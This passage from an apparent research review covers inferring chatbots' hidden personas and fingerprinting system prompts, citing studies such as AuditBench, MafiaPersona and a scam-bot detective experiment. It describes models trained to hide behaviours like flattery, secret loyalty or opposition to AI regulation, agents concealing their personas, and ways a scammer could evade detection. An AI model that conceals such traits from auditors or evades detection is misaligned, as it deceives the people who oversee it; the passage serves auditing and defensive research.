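An interrogator can use the same method if it can resend a conversation. Suppose it makes five copies of the conversation and asks in each what degree the target has. If the target picks from four degrees at random, all five answers will match only 0.4% of the time, so matching answers would suggest that the degree is in the prompt. But if the base model answers "bachelor's" 90% of the time when playing any teacher, all five will match about 59% of the time even if the prompt gives no degree. The experimenter can check for such a default by asking the same question of a target whose prompt specifies only that it is a teacher.

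The copies have to branch off before the target first mentions the detail. Once the target has named a university, the name is part of the conversation and the target can keep repeating it. Consistency within one conversation is therefore weak evidence that the detail came from the prompt.

### Targets with a reason to hide

Tang and colleagues assumed the target answers in good faith. A target trying to hide its persona may avoid a subject, give false answers, or behave like someone else.

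*MafiaPersona* (2026) tests personas by having seven agents play Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the hidden enemies among them through discussion. Each agent's prompt describes its traits, the behaviour that goes with them, and how they apply to the game. An agent is less likely to survive if its speech reveals those traits.

High neuroticism still showed, raising nervousness scores by 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations in models from five developers. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, even the smallest of these shifts means a randomly chosen neurotic agent would seem more nervous than a randomly chosen comparison agent about 90% of the time.

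Recognising the whole persona was much harder. Two independent methods agreed on an agent's persona 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and even when they agreed, both could be wrong. The result suggests that one extreme trait can remain visible under pressure while the rest of the persona becomes hard to identify. The agents' written reasoning also contained signs of their personas that they had kept out of their speech, but a black-box interrogator sees only the speech.

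A target that hides something may also reveal it through what it avoids. Kim and colleagues count evasive answers over a whole interview, but counting them by subject as well would help with persona inference. If the village teacher dodges six of eight questions about work but only one of twelve about everything else, it is probably hiding its job. If it dodges half the questions on every subject, it may just be a poor conversationalist or have too little in its prompt to draw on.

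### Looking for traits that come from training

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well an automated investigator can find hidden behaviours that come from training instead of a prompt. The 14 behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and opposition to AI regulation. The 56 target models rarely admit to them when asked.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can hold several conversations with the target and write system prompts for it. After producing 25,000 tokens of its own text, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if a classifier marks any of the ten as correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

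| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the target continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |

The 35.5% success rate is the closest to what a persona interrogator could expect, although ten guesses and control of the system prompt make the task easier. Most chatbot users couldn't use the other tools, even though those tools don't need access to the model's internals. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

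Many of the failures came from the investigator. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that reads the model's internal activity then pointed to AI policy, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs by asking about it. The target would show the behaviour when asked about the right topic, but the investigator had rarely raised that topic in chat alone.

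In another case, the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries describing this, but concluded that the model was trying to please the user. Listing rival explanations and asking a question to distinguish them would have helped more than gathering more evidence. For example, the investigator could have checked whether the enthusiasm still grew when the user wanted short, neutral answers.

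Extra evidence could even distract the investigator. When it could consult 50 ready-made test conversations, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It became better at noticing models that give in to users who are wrong, finding them in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that could only chat with it.

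These results don't transfer directly to prompted personas. A prompted persona is text that the model reads on every turn, so it can leak word for word, lose influence as the conversation grows, and disappear when the experimenter removes the prompt. A trained trait is in the model's weights, so there is no prompt to extract and starting a new conversation doesn't remove it. To detect it, the natural comparison is with the same model before training, which an outside investigator may not have. The distinction isn't absolute, because the AuditBench targets also have a system prompt that gives them a fictional model name, though it doesn't mention the hidden behaviour.

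The answer keys also differ. For a prompted persona, the key is the prompt, whether or not the target follows it. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that their targets showed the trained behaviours by testing each one in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Experiments with prompted personas would benefit from the same check before the interviews, because it shows which attributes the interrogator has a chance of finding.

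### What to test next

Several causes can produce similar transcripts, so each row of the table gives the likeliest cause and a test that could rule it out.

| Symptom in the transcript | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bears on the attribute | The interrogator didn't ask about it | Ask an open question on the subject in a new conversation |
| Clear clues, but a wrong guess | The interrogator misread them | Have other readers choose the persona from a line-up |
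| The target mentions being an AI or plays the role only partly | The persona prompt is too weak | Label how fully each reply plays the role, then try a stronger prompt |
| Targets with different personas all seem to have the same temperament | Base-model style | Ask the same questions of the base model without a persona |
| The job is clear, but the assigned trait isn't | The role or communication style masks the trait | Keep the trait and switch to casual conversation |
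| Early replies fit the persona, and later ones sound like an ordinary chatbot | Drift towards the default | Repeat a late question at the start of a new conversation |
| The target's style or claims come to resemble the interrogator's | Mirroring | Repeat the interview with an interrogator that writes differently |
| A detail changes between copies of the conversation | The target made it up | Check whether the prompt covers it, and leave it out of the score if not |
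| A detail never changes but isn't in the answer key | A default of the base model | Ask a target whose prompt gives only the occupation |
| The target avoids one subject and talks freely about others | Concealment | Make true and false suggestions about the subject and compare the reactions |
| A behaviour appears with some users or topics and not others | A narrow trigger | Change one thing at a time, such as the topic or who the interrogator claims to be |

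## Recognising the same hidden persona in another conversation

An investigator tracing scam bots can't check guesses about their personas against the real system prompts. The investigator can still answer an easier question, whether two conversations came from the same hidden configuration (the same base model with the same system prompt), without knowing what the prompt contains.

### Describing, attributing and fingerprinting

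| Question | Task | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is this persona like? | Persona inference | One conversation |
| Which of these known models or prompts produced it? | Attribution | Example conversations from every candidate |
| Did the same model and prompt produce both conversations? | Fingerprinting | Two conversations, and a detector trained on other prompts |

Suppose the village teacher books a haircut in one chat and a train ticket in another. Persona inference would describe an orderly, shy teacher. Attribution would pick the village-school prompt from a list of known prompts. Fingerprinting would establish only that the two chats share a persona.

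Researchers who study human writing distinguish the same three tasks, which *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls profiling, attribution and verification. The review *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) found far fewer papers on verification than on attribution.

"Fingerprinting" has other meanings in work on language models. *AdaptPrint* (2026) uses it for identifying an unknown model, and *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for testing whether one model derives from another. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) comes closer to the meaning here, because it tests whether the behaviour of a single online service has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the same problem as a statistical test that starts by assuming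 nothing has changed, and lists an edited system prompt among the possible changes.

### The detective experiment

White and colleagues published the main study of fingerprinting system prompts in June 2026 and revised it in October. Their detective agent holds an ordinary conversation with the target in one of 70 scenes. In 50 of the scenes, a customer or client deals with a business or service, such as when booking a flight. In the other 20, one speaker tries to persuade the other to do something, such as adopt a rescue pet.

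The targets use six base models and 40 system prompts, including variants of five of the prompts. The researchers collected 240,000 transcripts, about 14 for each combination of model, prompt and scene.

In the main fingerprinting test, the two transcripts in every pair share a scene and a base model, but only matching pairs also share a system prompt. Otherwise, a detector could succeed by recognising the subject or the base model. *Reach Into The CHOIR* shows how easily the base model can obscure a persona. A classifier covering several models recognised GPT-4.1's answers 99% of the time but identified the persona behind them only 1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

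White and colleagues' best detector is a cross-encoder, a small language model that reads both transcripts together and estimates the probability that they match. It can compare a phrase in one transcript directly with a phrase in the other. It reads only the target's messages, and its input limit is so small that the researchers cut each conversation to its first three turns.

The detector was trained on 15 of the 20 original prompts and tested on the other five. Each prompt sets a tone for an assistant, such as "playful yet capable" or "tactful and diplomatic", but doesn't give the target a biography. The target's role comes from the scene, so it is the same in both halves of a pair. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can recognise a manner of speaking. Personas with jobs and hobbies might be easier to match, because they also affect what the target talks about.

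### Attribution results

White and colleagues' classifiers identified the base model 98% of the time. They distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of the same model, with 95% accuracy. Prompts were harder to identify than models. Roytburg and Ippolito similarly found personas harder to identify than models (33% against 92%).

The table shows the percentage of conversations that the classifiers assigned to the right prompt. One classifier used word and letter patterns, and the other was a fine-tuned language model.

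| Base model | Two prompts, word patterns | Twenty prompts, word patterns | Twenty prompts, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97 | 55 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 51 | 63 |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 91 | 37 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 | 20 | 4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 5 | 5 |

The average for telling two prompts apart is 87% across the six models. The paper's text gives 91%, but that is the figure for Qwen alone.

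Accuracy falls with 20 prompts because the right one has to beat 19 others. If it had a 97.1% chance of beating each one, and the comparisons were independent, it would beat them all 57% of the time. GPT-4.1-nano's results are close to that.

The base model also matters a great deal. The two GPT-OSS models may follow instructions about tone less closely than GPT-4.1-nano does, which would leave any classifier less to detect.

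The classifier's accuracy drops below 80% on close paraphrases. This makes it harder for an investigator to identify the exact prompt, but it could help in tracking a scammer who occasionally rewords the prompt, because the bot would still sound much the same.

Attribution also requires new training data for every prompt on the list. Scammers can write new prompts faster than investigators can collect examples, so White and colleagues used fingerprinting instead.

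### Fingerprinting results

The researchers measure fingerprinting mainly by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen matching pair higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The cross-encoder reached an AUC of 0.77 from one pair of conversations. Counting shared phrases gave 0.59, and the best classifier based on word patterns gave 0.68. A bi-encoder, which converts each conversation into a vector separately and compares the vectors, reached 0.75.

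The bi-encoder may be more practical for large collections. To compare 1,000 conversations with each other, a cross-encoder must run on 499,500 pairs, while a bi-encoder processes each conversation only once. An investigator could use the bi-encoder to find likely matches and the cross-encoder to check them.

The test contains 8,400 pairs, so the paper's margin of error for the AUC is only about 0.01. But they all come from five prompts, which can form only ten combinations. Another five prompts might give a noticeably different result.

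The AUC rises sharply to 0.94 when the researchers take 50 conversations from each agent, have the detector judge 50 pairs, and count the votes. For a single pair, the detector recognises 75% of matches and wrongly reports a match for about 39% of the other pairs. If its errors were independent, 50 votes would raise the AUC above 0.999. Some prompts must therefore look alike across many conversations, and collecting more transcripts won't fully solve that.

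### What makes a match harder

White and colleagues ran most of their robustness tests on GPT-4.1-nano, which is easier to fingerprint than the average target (its AUC from one pair is 0.87). The size of each drop in AUC is therefore more informative than the final score.

Changing the detective's base model lowered the AUC by less than 0.03, and removing punctuation or changing the temperature lowered it by less than 0.02. Conversation length mattered much more. The AUC was 0.69 with only the target's first turn and 0.82 with the first two.

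Later parts of a conversation were also harder to match. When the researchers split 24-turn conversations into three-turn stretches, the AUC was about 0.87 within the first six turns and 0.77 after that, although combining votes from the later stretches raised the later figure to 0.82. The persona may have faded, as personas did in other long conversations. But the researchers had trained the detector only on opening turns, so the AUC may have fallen because later turns differ from the training data. Training the detector on later turns would help to distinguish these explanations.

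A scammer could also deliberately reword a bot's messages to avoid recognition. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote each of the target's messages, the AUC fell by 0.10, though using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. White and colleagues conclude that the detector relies more on content and tone than on surface habits. However, they asked GPT-4o-mini only to preserve the meaning. A scammer could ask it to give every bot the same neutral tone, which would probably lower the AUC further.

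### Airline assistants and scammers

The researchers also collected conversations from real systems, including 50 with each of five airlines' public assistants. They replaced the airlines' names with "the airline". In a further analysis, they also disguised destinations, currencies and flight codes, any of which could identify an airline.

This set is closer to real use, but it can't isolate the effect of the system prompt, because two airlines' assistants may also differ in their base models, tools and company policies. The researchers built the 1,800 pairs from only 250 conversations, so they warn against treating the pairs as independent.

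The other set contains 411 conversations with scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, collected through a honeypot (a decoy account set up to attract them). The researchers made 471 pairs of conversations from the same scammer identity, then swapped partners within each platform to make 471 pairs from different identities. Each conversation appears equally often in both groups, so the detector can't succeed by recognising a platform or an unusual conversation.

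The AUC was 0.96 on the original messages and 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that appeared in both halves of a pair. The paper's list of contributions gives an AUC of 0.87 but doesn't specify the setting.

A repeated script is good evidence that scams are connected, and investigators can use it. But an ordinary text search would find it too, so 0.81 is the better of the two scores for estimating what the detector adds.

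Even that figure may be slightly too high. If pairs from the same identity lost more messages, the detector could have used their shorter length as a clue. On the other hand, two identities the researchers labelled as different could belong to one criminal group, and then some of the detector's apparent errors would be correct. The labels record identities, not system prompts, so the test can't show that two scammers used the same prompt.

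### Why most flagged pairs can be wrong

A detector with a good AUC can still produce mostly false matches if true matches are rare. For example, if an investigator has conversations from 100 equally active bots, about 1 in 100 random pairs of conversations will come from the same bot.

From a single pair of conversations, White and colleagues' detector can find 36.7% of true matches while falsely flagging 9.5% of the other pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs, 100 are true matches and the detector flags 37 of them. It also flags about 941 of the 9,900 others. Only 37 of the 978 flagged pairs are correct, or 3.8%. In general,

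share correct = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of pairs that truly match, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this to the paper's recommended settings, which find as many matches as possible while keeping false alarms below 10%.

| Conversations per agent | Hit rate | False alarms | Flagged pairs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
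| 5 | 32.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 36.7% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 55.8% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 76.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |

Using 50 conversations instead of 20 finds many more matches, but a flagged pair is no more likely to be correct, because the setting used for 50 also allows more false alarms. For 90% of flagged pairs to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7.3% to below 0.1%.

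The paper also reports a more favourable result for 50 conversations, with a hit rate of 89.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.96%. At those rates, about 49% of flagged pairs would be correct. The two results can't both come from the same detector on the same test, because allowing more false alarms can't reduce the number of matches a detector finds. The less favourable result is safer to plan with.

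Grouping conversations into networks makes false matches more harmful. If the investigator has 1,000 conversations, ten from each bot, and compares them one pair at a time, each conversation will have about three true links and 94 false ones. Joining all linked conversations would probably merge most of the bots into one false group.

Fingerprinting works much better for checking a specific suspicion. Suppose two accounts have used the same payment details, and the investigator already thinks there is an even chance that they share a bot. A match from one pair of conversations raises the probability to 79%, and a match from 50 pairs raises it to 91%.

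### From a match to an operator

Even a correct match doesn't identify who runs the bot. White and colleagues suggest first grouping conversations by fingerprint, then using attribution to find the company that provides the base model.

That second step depends on the base model being in the classifier's set of known models. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identified models from the way they used web browsers, with an F1 above 70% for most known models. It was much less reliable at detecting when an agent used an unfamiliar model, with an AUC only somewhat above 0.60 for many agents. The 98% accuracy in the detective experiment was likewise for a choice among six models.

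The provider then has to find the right customer. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose sending the bot a distinctive piece of text, such as an unusual reference code, and asking the provider to search its logs for the account that received it. This doesn't work if scammers run the model on their own computers, which they could do with four of the six models in White and colleagues' experiment.

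A match also doesn't prove that the prompts are identical. Dastidar (2026) argues in *Behind the Prompt* that different hidden instructions can make an agent produce the same output, so nobody can work out the instruction from a single action. Two unrelated shops might both tell their assistants to be friendly and professional, and their chats could match for that reason alone.

### The risk to privacy

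The same method could link the pseudonyms of people who have done nothing wrong. A personal assistant's instructions may include its user's job, habits and preferred tone. If the user has the assistant write under two pseudonyms, a match between the texts could reveal that one person is behind both. White and colleagues raised this risk but did not test it.

Related experiments suggest that recognising a hidden persona from conversation is realistic. In *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), assistants with access to private information handled routine tasks such as booking a hotel. Another model saw only the request and the assistant's reply, and made three guesses about the user's health, religion or finances. A reply asking for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, for example, suggests diabetes without mentioning it.

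The researchers instructed the assistants to protect privacy and sampled five replies for each case. Three of the five assistants stated the sensitive fact outright in fewer than 1% of cases. But the other model could infer it from at least one reply in 16% to 25% of cases, after subtracting how often it made the same guess when the assistant had no sensitive information.

Hiding the user's name wouldn't prevent this. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that the appointments an agent books for one household can reveal whose agent it is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which studied people's own accounts, concludes that platforms should assume pseudonymous users can be linked at scale. It also notes that researchers can't verify a match if the user has never revealed their identity. False matches could therefore go uncorrected, and they would be common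 in searches of many accounts.

White and colleagues propose restricting fingerprinting to public commercial services and coordinated malicious operations. Investigators would have to confirm that a target belongs to one of these groups before contacting it, remove personal information before storing transcripts, and record their reasons for each investigation. They would also have to stop if the first replies contained highly personal details. The researchers want any published software to enforce these rules by default.

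A snoop with the code could remove the rules or ignore them. The rule about personal details would be hard to apply to romance scams, because the bot's prompt may contain a lot of invented family history. An investigator would have to decide from a few messages whether a story about a late husband came from a scam bot or from a real person's assistant.
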